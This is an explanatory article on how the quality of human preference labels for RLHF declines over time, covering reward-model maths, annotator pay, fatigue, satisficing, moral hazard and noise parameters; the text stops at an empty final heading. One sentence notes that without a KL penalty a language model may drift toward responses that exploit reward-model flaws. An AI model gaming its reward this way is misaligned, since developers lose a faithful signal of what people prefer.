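# Quality decline in human preference labelling for AI training

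## How human preference labels are made and what makes one good

Human preference labelling is paid work in which a person reads two responses from an AI model to the same prompt and records which is better. This record is called a preference label, and the person is called an annotator (some sources say labeller, rater or worker). AI companies collect these labels in large numbers to train chatbots through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two independent papers from 2011, which proposed using comparisons between behaviours, instead of numerical rewards, to work out what a machine should aim for.

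Careful comparison is slow, and an annotator who stops reading carefully can still produce labels that look the same in the dataset as careful ones. How much harm these labels do depends on what happens to them afterwards.

### One label, from prompt to trained model

Before collecting preference labels, the developer trains a language model to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate example answers that people wrote. The imitation step is called supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that good example answers are expensive to write, and that for qualities like politeness or tone, no single answer is the correct one to imitate. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the developer asks for comparisons.

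Liu, Shi and Sun take their example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check for current information. The annotator preferred the GPT-4 response.

Many labelling interfaces ask which response is better and by how much. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie that Anthropic used for its early Claude models. Almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same.

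Next the developer fits a reward model, whose job is to give any response a score. The usual recipe is to take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects these scores to the annotator's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

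Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the difference between them is the reward gap. The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability the same, so a score means something only relative to other scores.

Fitting means adjusting the scores until the labels in the dataset are as probable as the model can make them. Each label contributes one term, log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and the developer maximises the sum. Suppose the scores currently put the Ramaphosa response 1 point ahead, which implies a 0.73 probability that a labeller chooses it. Another label in its favour pushes the gap up with a force of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, while a label against it pushes the gap down with a force of 0.73. If 100 people labelled this pair and 73 chose Ramaphosa,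 the pushes would cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap would stay at 1. The gap therefore estimates how often people choose one response over the other. In the standard set-up each pair has only one label, so the reward model has to estimate those frequencies by pooling pairs with similar text.

In the last step, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, PPO) shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. Liu, Shi and Sun write the objective as the average score minus a penalty, which is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output has moved from where it started. Without the penalty, the language model may drift towards responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a separate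 reward model lets developers train on material that nobody has labelled. As a result, whatever the reward model learned from the labels, right or wrong, spreads well beyond the pairs that people read.

Some developers skip the separate reward model: direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same chosen and rejected pairs to update the language model directly.

### Who does the labelling, and how long it takes

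Much of the work goes through brokers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that recruit people to write prompts and grade outputs for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Lambert writes that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000 over several batches, and that the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the two sides settle what they want. They also agree on detailed instructions for annotators, which people outside the lab normally don't see.

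Some labelling workforces are large. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes an internal document that mentions more than 10,000 on some projects. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Academic groups more often recruit on crowd platforms such as Prolific, where *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) paid workers $14 an hour. Some developers use small teams instead. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months.

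Pay varies widely, and most published figures cover AI training work in general, not just comparisons. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to salary data compiled by Mercor and reported in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in September 2026. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25, and licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance get $75 to $200. Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour to doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Pay also depends on the platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found on 4 December 2026 that, for the same kind of work, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one to US residents.

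What does a careful comparison take? CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, logged 419 seconds, about seven minutes, for one choice between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. The annotators had to read the query and both responses closely before they could form a view. A rater on Google's AI products had a timer of 30 minutes per task, which her employer later cut to 15, to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, in a Guardian report that casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces. The contractor GlobalLogic paid such raters $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. (Google's position is that their ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models.)

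Quicker judgements are also common. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took slightly under a minute per item, excluding long pauses, to pick a category for helpfulness or harmlessness. They then took about five times as long to talk through their reasons. The Skywork annotators spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70.

At $31 an hour, a seven-minute comparison costs about $3.60 in wages and a one-minute judgement about $0.50. The tasks differ in length and difficulty, so the quick judgements were not necessarily careless. But faster judgements cost much less, and the reward model receives a single "A" or "B" either way.

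### Quality without a correct answer

A preference label can rarely be called plainly wrong, as a label of "cat" on a photograph of a dog can. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, note that there is typically no "true label", because different annotators may legitimately prefer different responses. For example, Lambert asks students which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, a question with no correct answer to look up. Even for factual questions, one response may be more accurate and the other clearer. CH-Wang and colleagues observe that one response rarely beats the other in every respect.

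So it makes more sense to judge a label's quality by how it was made. A label is good if the annotator read both responses and based the label on their considered judgement under the instructions they had. Liu, Wang and colleagues use this idea in their model of annotators, which assumes that an annotator judges some items carefully and that the labels on the rest are effectively random. Nobody can observe care directly, though, so companies have to rely on things they can count.

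**Accuracy against an expert** is the share of an annotator's labels that match those of a specialist or senior annotator on the same items. It works well when the expert knows something checkable, such as the right dose of a drug. On matters of taste, it mostly measures how similar the annotator's preferences are to the expert's. Suppose 60% of careful readers prefer poem A. If the annotator and the expert are both careful readers from this population, they will give the same label with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely better than guessing. If 95% preferred A, the probability would be about 0.91. A low accuracy score can therefore result from close comparisons as easily as from poor work.

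**Agreement between annotators** compares the labels of people of equal standing. The usual statistic, κ, corrects for chance. A κ of 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. CH-Wang and colleagues had four annotators label the same 100 items and found a κ of 0.47. If "A" and "B" were equally common, two annotators with that κ would match on about 73% of items. The researchers call this agreement moderate and attribute it to the difficulty of the judgements.

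**Self-consistency** means that an annotator gives the same label to the same pair on a second occasion. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back after three days and repeated a total of 75 judgements without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be ten points off in either direction, and a participant who switched to "about the same" presumably counted as inconsistent. Still, these participants were judging answers to their own past questions that involved their own personal details, so their preferences should be more stable than most annotators'.

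A label can score perfectly on one of these measures and fail another. An annotator who always picks the longer response without reading it is perfectly self-consistent, and on the South African question their label also matches any expert's, by luck. But if the longer response to a medical question recommends a dangerous dose, the same annotator's label is wrong by the expert's standard and still self-consistent. If the other annotators also like long answers, agreement is high too.

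An annotator might also read both goldfish poems closely and prefer the loosely rhymed one, while the expert and all the other annotators prefer the one in neat couplets. That label fails on accuracy and agreement, but the annotator would repeat it next week, and it is a good label by the definition above. Another annotator might find the two poems nearly equal, choose A on Monday and B on Thursday, and fail on self-consistency despite being careful both times.

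No single score is enough to tell whether an annotator is working carefully, and a fall in any one score has several possible causes.

### What the standard formula takes for granted

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the two responses' scores, with no term for who the annotator was, how long they had been working or whether they read the responses. Standard training therefore assumes that **every label comes from the same fixed choice process**. For a given pair, the chance of choosing A is σ(r_A − r_B), whether the label is an annotator's fifth or five-thousandth. Liu, Wang and colleagues state a version of this as a formal assumption, that each human label is a random draw from the true preference probability, and remark that the field has relied on it widely and "unconsciously".

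At least some annotators violate this assumption. International Business Times reports that a contractor who had trained models for several firms told 404 Media that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Each of those choices counts as much in the sum as one made after seven minutes of close reading. An annotator who starts a job carefully and ends it by guessing violates the assumption less obviously, because the process behind the labels changes partway through but the formula stays the same. Later refinements of the formula add a noise parameter for this.

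The other assumption is that **the labels are independent given the items compared**. Once someone knows the two responses in every pair and their scores, seeing one label should not help them predict another. The sum requires this because adding the logarithms of the label probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the product is the probability of the whole dataset only if the labels are independent in this way. Liu, Wang and colleagues make the same assumption about an annotator and an expert who label the same item, and call it "very natural".

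Assuming that labels are independent is reasonable if each annotator works alone and has no habits. But if an annotator favours longer responses, anyone who has seen their first nine labels could predict the tenth from the word counts. People who work from the same instructions or the same reviewer's corrections may also lean the same way. This dependence doesn't necessarily bias the scores, as long as each label on its own still follows the formula. However, 10,000 dependent labels can carry much less information than 10,000 independent ones, and the standard fit treats them as equally informative.

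## Why annotators put in less effort as the work goes on

An annotator's labels can get worse during a job for several reasons, and fatigue is only one of them. Suppose an annotator four hours into a shift has to compare two long answers to a medical question. If they are fatigued, they try to compare the answers but can't keep both in mind. If they have disengaged, they could compare them but aren't paying attention. If they are satisficing, they read only until they have a choice that will probably be accepted, perhaps after the first paragraph of each answer. If they have learned a shortcut, they pick the longer answer because longer answers have usually been accepted.

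A break, quality-based pay, or harder pairs would affect the labels differently depending on which of these causes is at work. Practice should also be included in the comparison, because it too changes how people work over time.

| | After a break | With pay that rewards quality | On harder pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Quality recovers, if the break is long enough | Little improvement once the annotator is tired | Quality falls sooner |
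| Disengagement | Partial recovery, since the work is as dull as before | Quality recovers | Depends on whether the difficulty is interesting |
| Satisficing | Little change | The annotator reads further before stopping | Quality falls most, since a full comparison costs most |
| Learned shortcut | No change | No change, or heavier use of the shortcut if it passes checks | Errors gather where the shortcut favours the worse response, whether or not the pair is hard |
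| Practice | The gain in speed mostly survives | Little change | Quality holds |

These are predictions, and few people can test the first column on real labelling work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that preference datasets usually don't record time on task, breaks or workload. Most of the evidence therefore comes from laboratory psychology and surveys.

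### Tired, or no longer interested

Psychologists have studied failing attention mostly through vigilance tasks, in which a person watches a screen for rare targets. Performance usually falls as the task goes on. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) write in *Advances in vigilance research* that the reason is still a central open question after more than 75 years of research.

The depletion account holds that demanding work uses up a limited mental resource, which rest restores. The opportunity-cost account holds that capacity stays constant, but people weigh the task against other uses of their attention, including daydreaming. *Feeling the force* explains that, on this second account, a task with a fixed reward becomes less worthwhile the longer it goes on, until people withdraw effort. Annotators paid by the hour do earn more by continuing, but they earn nothing extra for being careful, so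 the account still predicts that they will become less careful.

In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested whether attention declines because a mental resource runs out or because people disengage. In their first experiment, 595 students spent nine minutes pressing a key whenever a 0 appeared among Ds and backward Ds. Everyone had the same ten-second pauses, but only half of the students learned their accuracy during each pause. Sensitivity, a measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets, fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by only 0.03 with it. This favours disengagement, because telling people their score shouldn't restore a depleted resource. In a third experiment, at a more selective university, feedback had no effect. The researchers suggest that it mainly helps people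 who score lower on reasoning tests, an explanation they arrived at after seeing the results.

A longer experiment also points to motivation. In *The Effects of Time on Task in Response Selection* (Möckel, Beste and Wascher, 2015), 14 people responded to shapes for more than three hours while ignoring which side of the screen each shape appeared on. After breaks of about ten minutes, fatigue ratings returned almost to their starting level, but motivation recovered only partly. Errors in the last hour were correlated with low motivation (0.61) but not with fatigue. With only 14 people, though, the true correlation with motivation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

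The best evidence for real fatigue comes from an experiment that tried to rule out boredom. In *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity*, Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues (2015) recruited 18 people who already did Sudoku for pleasure. The participants solved puzzles for two hours and took a memory test before, between and after the puzzle sessions. Correct answers on the test earned 1, 10 or 50 points, which were exchanged for money. Memory performance worsened over the session, and higher rewards did not make up for the decline. Bodily responses to reward, such as changes in pupil size, stayed as strong as at the start, so the participants apparently still cared about the rewards.

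People can tire at work they enjoy, and they can lose interest before they tire. Annotation probably involves both, but it is hard to tell how much of each from vigilance tasks such as watching for zeros, because comparing two responses is much more varied. Many annotators also set their own pace, which tends to help, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The same review cites evidence that performance declines steeply on very easy and very hard tasks and less on those in between, although researchers have not always replicated this. It also reports that rewards improve performance only in brief bursts.

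Fatigue may also affect careful annotators most. *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions* reports that fatigue grew with the effort people exerted, while rest periods of the same length added none. If labelling works the same way, an annotator who skims for four hours ends the shift less tired than one who reads everything. People who aren't trying hard may also show little or no decline, according to *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*. An annotator whose quality stays steady may therefore have great stamina or may have put in little effort from the start.

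Feeling tired doesn't guarantee bad work either. In *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, people kept up their speed and accuracy through a demanding 32-minute task while feeling more and more fatigued. Twenty minutes afterwards, they still felt more tired than before they began. Annotators may likewise still feel tired after a short break, though the tiredness may not have made their labels worse.

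### Good enough answers and shortcuts

The idea of satisficing in surveys goes back at least to Krosnick and Alwin's *Satisficing* (1987), which proposed that respondents often settle for a satisfactory answer when finding the best one would take a lot of thought and motivation. Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) developed the idea by distinguishing respondents who search their memory incompletely, or with a bias, from those who don't search it at all. For an annotator, the milder version is comparing only the opening paragraphs of the responses, and the extreme version is what survey researchers call mental coin-flipping.

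A satisficing annotator may be alert and reasonably willing, but they work only to the standard they think will be accepted. Tying pay to quality should therefore matter more than giving annotators rest.

Shortcuts are hard to recognise because they produce consistent labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among common errors in preference data. It separately lists annotator drift, meaning labels that change over time. But an annotator can drift into a shortcut, for example by reading the answers at first and gradually coming to rely on their length.

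People who use a shortcut to choose can look as if they are choosing at random. Sandorf (2018), in *Did You Miss Something?*, analysed an online survey that asked people to choose between options with different features and costs. He classed respondents as inattentive if they moved on before an information video could have finished. Their choices at first looked more random than other people's, but the difference disappeared once the model allowed for people who ignored some of the features. Many inattentive respondents were apparently choosing by cost, which needed no explanation, and ignoring the rest. An annotator who chooses by word count could look just as random to a model that includes only quality.

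Annotators also speed up with practice, as they learn the instructions by heart and recognise common faults more quickly, so a fall from seven minutes per label to four is not in itself evidence that they are putting in less effort. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students labelling the sentiment of tweets in Setswana. The students' largest gain in speed came while agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply later, after their speed had levelled off. Sandorf cites survey research with a similar problem. In two of three surveys, people who failed attention checks took as long on average as people who passed.

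### Why hidden effort tends to be low

Even an annotator who never tires may have a reason to skim, because the annotator makes the effort while someone else benefits from it and cannot see it. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

1. A careful label costs the annotator more effort than a careless one.
2. The company cannot see the effort.
3. Pay depends only weakly on the quality of the labels.
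4. The annotator weighs pay against effort and little else.
5. So the annotator puts in less effort than the company would choose to pay for if it could see it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since a close comparison can take seven minutes. The second is mostly true. Companies can log time and clicks, but a page can stay open while nobody reads it. The third varies between employers and holds most clearly where annotators earn a flat rate per hour or task. The fourth, which people often leave unstated, is the weakest.

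Liu and colleagues turn the argument into a model. The annotator chooses an attention rate, η, which is the share of items they judge with care. Their payoff is

G(w) − E(η)

where w is the wage, G is what the money is worth to them and E is the cost of effort. This cost rises with η, and Liu and colleagues allow it to rise faster as η approaches 1, since going from 95% to 96% careful may be harder than going from 50% to 51%. If the wage is the same whatever the annotator does, only the second term depends on η, and the best choice is η = 0. If the wage depends on a check, the annotator raises η until a little more care would cost as much as it adds in expected pay. The company would like to dictate η directly but can only choose how to pay, and how close it can get to its ideal depends on how informative the checks are.

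Not all real annotators on flat pay choose η = 0, so the model is incomplete. It also doesn't depend on annotators being dishonest, and Liu and colleagues explicitly decline to assume bad intentions.

### Why low effort becomes declining effort

Moral hazard explains why effort is low, but not why it falls. In the model above, the annotator picks one η for the whole batch, so someone who reasons this way would skim from the first label. Effort drift, meaning a change in care over time, requires something else to change during the job.

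Annotators could grow tired, which would make each careful label harder than the last. They could find the work less rewarding as their interest fades. *Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality* reviews experiments in which motivation fell with time on task while boredom, mind-wandering and off-task media use rose. Annotators could also learn how rarely anyone checks their labels.

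Learning can produce a decline without any tiredness or boredom. Here is an example with invented numbers. Skimming saves the annotator $1.25 worth of effort per label, which at $31 an hour is a little under two and a half minutes. A failed check costs them $20. Skimmed labels fail half of checks. Careful labels fail a fifth, because careful people sometimes disagree with the checker. If the annotator believes that a share q of labels gets checked, care reduces their expected penalty per label by

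q × (0.5 − 0.2) × $20 = $6q

Care pays only if $6q is more than $1.25, which means that q must be above 20.8%.

Suppose the annotator starts out believing that the company checks 30% of labels, so that care is worth $1.80 and they read everything. They hold this belief with a weight of 100 observations, as if they had already seen 100 labels and 30 checks. After n more labels, k of them checked, their estimate is

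(30 + k) / (100 + n)

The company actually checks 5% of labels. After 20 labels, the annotator has been checked about once and estimates the check rate at 25.8%. After 40 labels, the estimate is 22.9%. After about 58 labels, it drops below 20.8% and the annotator starts to skim.

The annotator has correctly concluded that care isn't worth the effort to them. At the true checking rate, it saves them 30 cents in penalties but takes effort they value at $1.25. The pairs, the pay and the annotator's energy haven't changed, so a week's holiday wouldn't make them more careful.

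The timing of the switch depends heavily on how firmly the annotator held the first belief. A weight of 1,000 observations would delay the switch until about 579 labels. With the original weight and a $50 penalty, the switch would come after 650 labels. If a failed check cost more than about $83, careful work would be worthwhile even at a 5% checking rate, and the annotator would never switch. The example assumes that the annotator can tell when a check has happened. Someone who hears only about failed checks would learn more slowly.

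Each annotator in this example cuts their effort abruptly. But annotators start with different beliefs, so they do this at different times, and average quality across a workforce would fall gradually. A smooth decline in the average is therefore weak evidence that individuals are gradually tiring.

Shortcuts make it even harder to stay careful. Suppose the longer response is the accepted answer in 65% of checked pairs. Always choosing it then fails only 35% of checks and takes no more effort than guessing. Compared with this shortcut, care reduces the failure rate by only 15 percentage points, so it is worth the effort only if the annotator believes that the company checks more than 41.7% of labels. The annotator who initially believed that the company checks 30% would take the shortcut from the first label.

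### Why preference labels are more exposed than image labels

Workers who label images face moral hazard too, because they can click without looking. But checking whether a photograph shows a cat takes only a second or two, so clicking blindly saves very little time.

Comparing responses takes a lot of work. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) break the job into understanding the conversation, reading both responses, finding the parts that correspond, judging each difference and combining those judgements into one choice. They recruited 160 people on Prolific to compare pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. With an ordinary side-by-side display, participants matched the dataset's preferred response 61.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers had already removed pairs that needed specialist knowledge, and they excluded participants who answered in under ten seconds.

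Some of the mismatches must be real differences in taste. But when the interface split the responses into single claims and linked the similar ones, the match rose to 66.3%, though each comparison took 18 seconds longer. So at least part of the problem was that the responses were hard to read, and more willing annotators would not have eliminated it.

Checks are weaker for preference labels because there is no correct answer. Suppose workers sort photographs into ten categories, where careful labels fail 2% of checks and random ones fail 90%. With the same $1.25 saving and $20 penalty as in the example above, though both are generous for a photograph, workers are better off being careful if they believe the company checks more than 7.1% of labels. For the preference labels, the threshold was 20.8%. It is higher because a preference label has only two possible values, so a guess passes half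 the time, and because a careful annotator can fail by having a different opinion.

The consequences of poor labelling also come late, because the company trains a model on the labels weeks or months afterwards. Liu and colleagues note that each annotator's labels go into a pool with other people's and often with AI-generated data. If the finished chatbot gives poor medical advice, nobody can trace it to the annotator who skimmed the medical pairs. Image labels are pooled too, but a reviewer can open the photograph later and see that the label is wrong.

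### Users who give feedback for free

Some preference labels come from users rather than paid annotators. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers to their question and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, because they know what they wanted and often know the subject better than a hired annotator.

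Moral hazard in the usual sense hardly applies to users, since they are not paid for this work. They also compare only a few pairs of answers at a time, so they are unlikely to tire. But they have no obligation to read either answer and lose nothing by clicking at random to get back to what they were doing. The company also has fewer ways to check their choices. It cannot slip in gold questions (items with a known or agreed answer), because users write their own questions, and it cannot readily ask them to judge the same pair again.

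Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If users in general prefer model A's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η should choose it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Suppose a fully attentive user picks A 80% of the time (μ = 0.8). A user who clicks at random picks A 50% of the time, and one who is half attentive picks it 65% of the time. The company can estimate each user's attentiveness, η, from their record and keep only the labels from attentive users.

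The method needs a good estimate of μ, because a user who chooses A 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6 or mostly careless (η = 0.2) if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples, which would estimate μ only to within 10 or 15 percentage points. The formula also assumes that each user asks a typical mix of questions. Someone who asks only for recipes, which both models might write equally well, would split their choices evenly and look careless even if they read every response carefully.

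### What keeps effort up

One objection to the moral hazard argument is that many people work carefully when nobody is watching. Annotators want to keep their jobs, platforms select people through qualification tests, and some annotators take pride in accurate work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose main concern is strain that affects many annotators at once, also list selection, training, qualification filters, feedback and pay among the factors that determine annotation quality. Evidence from other skilled work also supports this objection. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites a study of mammogram reading, where a missed sign can be fatal, that found no decline in readers' ability to detect cancer.

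Reputation increases the penalty for failing a check. In the invented example, when 5% of labels are checked, careful work is financially worthwhile once a failed check costs the annotator more than about $83, which is less than three hours' pay at $31 an hour. Losing access to a platform would cost most annotators far more than that. But careful annotators also fail checks, about once per 100 labels, compared with 2.5 times for skimmers. A company that dismissed people for one failure would soon lose its careful annotators, so it has to wait for a pattern of failures, which takes longer to appear when checks are rare. The threat of dismissal is also weaker near the end of a contract, when annotators have less future work to lose.

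Qualification tests are better at showing that someone can do the work well than that they will keep doing so. Candidates have good reason to concentrate during the test. If the company then checks their work much less often, the test may add to the later decline in effort by leading them to expect frequent checks at first, an expectation they slowly lower as they work.

Annotators who take pride in their work have a reason for care that doesn't depend on checks, which answers the fourth premise. In the example, someone who valued doing a label properly at more than 95 cents would keep reading at a 5% checking rate. This seems to me the strongest part of the reply, and it probably explains why flat pay doesn't reduce everyone to guessing. But that is a high value to keep placing on each of thousands of labels, especially if the work gets duller. And when an employer halves the time allowed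 for a task, as happened to the Google rater in the Guardian's report, even a conscientious annotator may have to skim.

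## Representing effort as a noise parameter in a choice model

An annotator who skims two answers about headache tablets will probably notice if one is in the wrong language, but may miss a dose that is slightly too high. The plain Bradley–Terry formula doesn't distinguish careful from careless reading, so researchers add a parameter to it. One option is choice precision (β), which describes how finely an annotator can tell better responses from worse ones. Another is the attention rate (η) from the moral hazard model, where the annotator judges some items carefully and guesses on the rest.

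The two numbers describe nearly the same behaviour on close pairs but not on easy ones, and this difference affects how many extra labels a company needs to make up for careless work.

### Choice precision

Suppose response A has a score of r_A and response B a score of r_B. The annotator doesn't see these scores. They form an impression of each response, which equals its score plus some error:

impression of A = r_A + ε_A

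impression of B = r_B + ε_B

The annotator chooses the response that made the better impression. Economists call this a random utility model. The annotator chooses A whenever the difference in errors, ε_B − ε_A, is smaller than A's reward minus B's, so the probability of choosing A depends on how the errors are distributed.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. For a Gumbel error of scale 1, the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Write Δ for the reward gap r_A − r_B. If A's error happens to be x, the annotator chooses A when B's error is below x + Δ. Averaging that probability over all possible values of x, with the substitution t = e^(−x), gives

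P(A preferred to B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−Δ))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

If the errors are b times as large, a given gap counts for only 1/b as much. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give this more general result as σ((r_A − r_B)/b). Setting β = 1/b turns it into the usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

Each error has variance π²/(6β²), or a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. Halving β therefore doubles the typical error and quadruples its variance.

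The errors can follow distributions other than the Gumbel. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone model, which is older than Bradley–Terry. With the same error variance as at β = 1, the Thurstone model gives a probability of choosing A of 0.709 for a gap of 1, compared with 0.731 from the logistic formula. For a gap of 3, the probabilities are 0.951 and 0.953. Few datasets could distinguish curves this close, and the logistic version is easier to work with.

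At β = 0, the annotator picks each response half the time, however far apart the scores are. At β = 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. As β grows, the annotator comes closer to always choosing the higher-scoring response. At β = 5, they choose it in 99.3% of pairs whose scores differ by 1. Some researchers also allow negative values, for annotators who tend to choose the lower-scoring response.

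β = 1 doesn't mean perfect care, though. It is a convention, and it fixes the units in which the company measures reward. If all the scores doubled and β halved, every choice probability would stay the same. An annotator with β = 0.5 is half as precise as whoever sets the scale, and it takes further information to know whether that reference group was careful. (The letter also has other uses. In DPO, and in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), β controls how far training may move the language model from its starting point, which has nothing to do with annotators.)

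The effect of a given β depends on how different the responses are. Suppose the score gaps between paired responses follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2. An annotator with β = 1 chooses the higher-scoring response on about 78% of pairs, and one with β = 0.5 on about 67%. The more careful annotator, with β = 1, also drops to about 67% if the gaps are half as wide. Sun and colleagues conclude that a company can improve its labels either by finding better annotators or by choosing more varied responses to compare.

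There is some disagreement about where the randomness comes from. In Sun and colleagues' main interpretation, each annotator has a fixed, personal view of every response and would always give the same pair the same label. The label looks random only because the company can't predict which annotator will get the pair. If the randomness instead comes from perceptual errors that vary from one viewing to the next, an annotator with β = 1 who sees a pair with a gap of 1 twice gives the same answer only 61% of the time. Both interpretations lead to the same formula when each pair has one label. But β measures effort only under the second interpretation, because differences in taste don't shrink when people read more carefully.

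### The attention rate

The formula for the attention rate is the one that Cai and Li use for chatbot users, rearranged and with σ(r_A − r_B) in place of μ:

P(A preferred to B) = ησ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η)/2

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use both formulas to describe an annotator's commitment, with 1 as full commitment and 0 as random labelling in each. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used an early version of the attention rate in one of the first RLHF papers to use deep learning. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. This corresponds to η = 0.9 for everyone, so people would choose the worse response 5% of the time even on the easiest pair.

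Here is how an annotator at half strength compares with a fully careful one under each formula:

| Reward gap | Careful (β = 1, η = 1) | Half precision (β = 0.5) | Half attention (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.690 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.741 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.750 |

The formulas give almost the same predictions at a gap of 1. Their predictions differ widely at a gap of 4, because an annotator with low precision still gets obvious cases right, while one who flips a coin on half the pairs can never choose the better response more than 75% of the time. Easy pairs are therefore more useful for telling the two apart. If the company knew the gaps, it would need about 65 labels at a gap of 4, but nearly 40,000 at a gap of 1, to distinguish half precision from half attention with a 5% chance of a false alarm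 and a 20% chance of missing the difference.

Some datasets contain few easy pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how strongly people would prefer one response over the other in several public datasets. They found that most pairs in the PKU dataset were close to an even split, while most in the Skywork dataset had a clear favourite. A company whose data resembled PKU would struggle to tell which formula fits its annotators, or whether they were being careful.

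The two formulas also describe different behaviour. β suits a satisficing annotator who compares only the opening paragraphs and so sees only part of what distinguishes the responses, while η suits one who answers some pairs at random (mental coin-flipping). The same person can do both, and a company can combine the parameters as ησ(β(r_A − r_B)) + (1 − η)/2, but it then needs a good mix of easy and hard pairs to estimate two numbers per person.

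In another formula, the annotator sometimes reports the reverse of their judgement. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives it as qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ), where q is the chance of an unreversed answer. Because σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), this simplifies to the attention formula with η = 2q − 1. An annotator who reverses a quarter of their judgements (q = 0.75) therefore produces the same pattern of labels as one who guesses on half of all pairs, and the two cannot be distinguished from their choices alone, however much data is collected.

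Neither β nor η suits an annotator who has learned to pick the longer answer, because that annotator's choices aren't random. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model, FactorBT, that replaces the coin flip with a choice based on irrelevant features such as an item's position on the screen. Response length could be one of these features, but the company has to think of it first, and some of the preference for longer answers may be genuine.

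### Letting effort change over time

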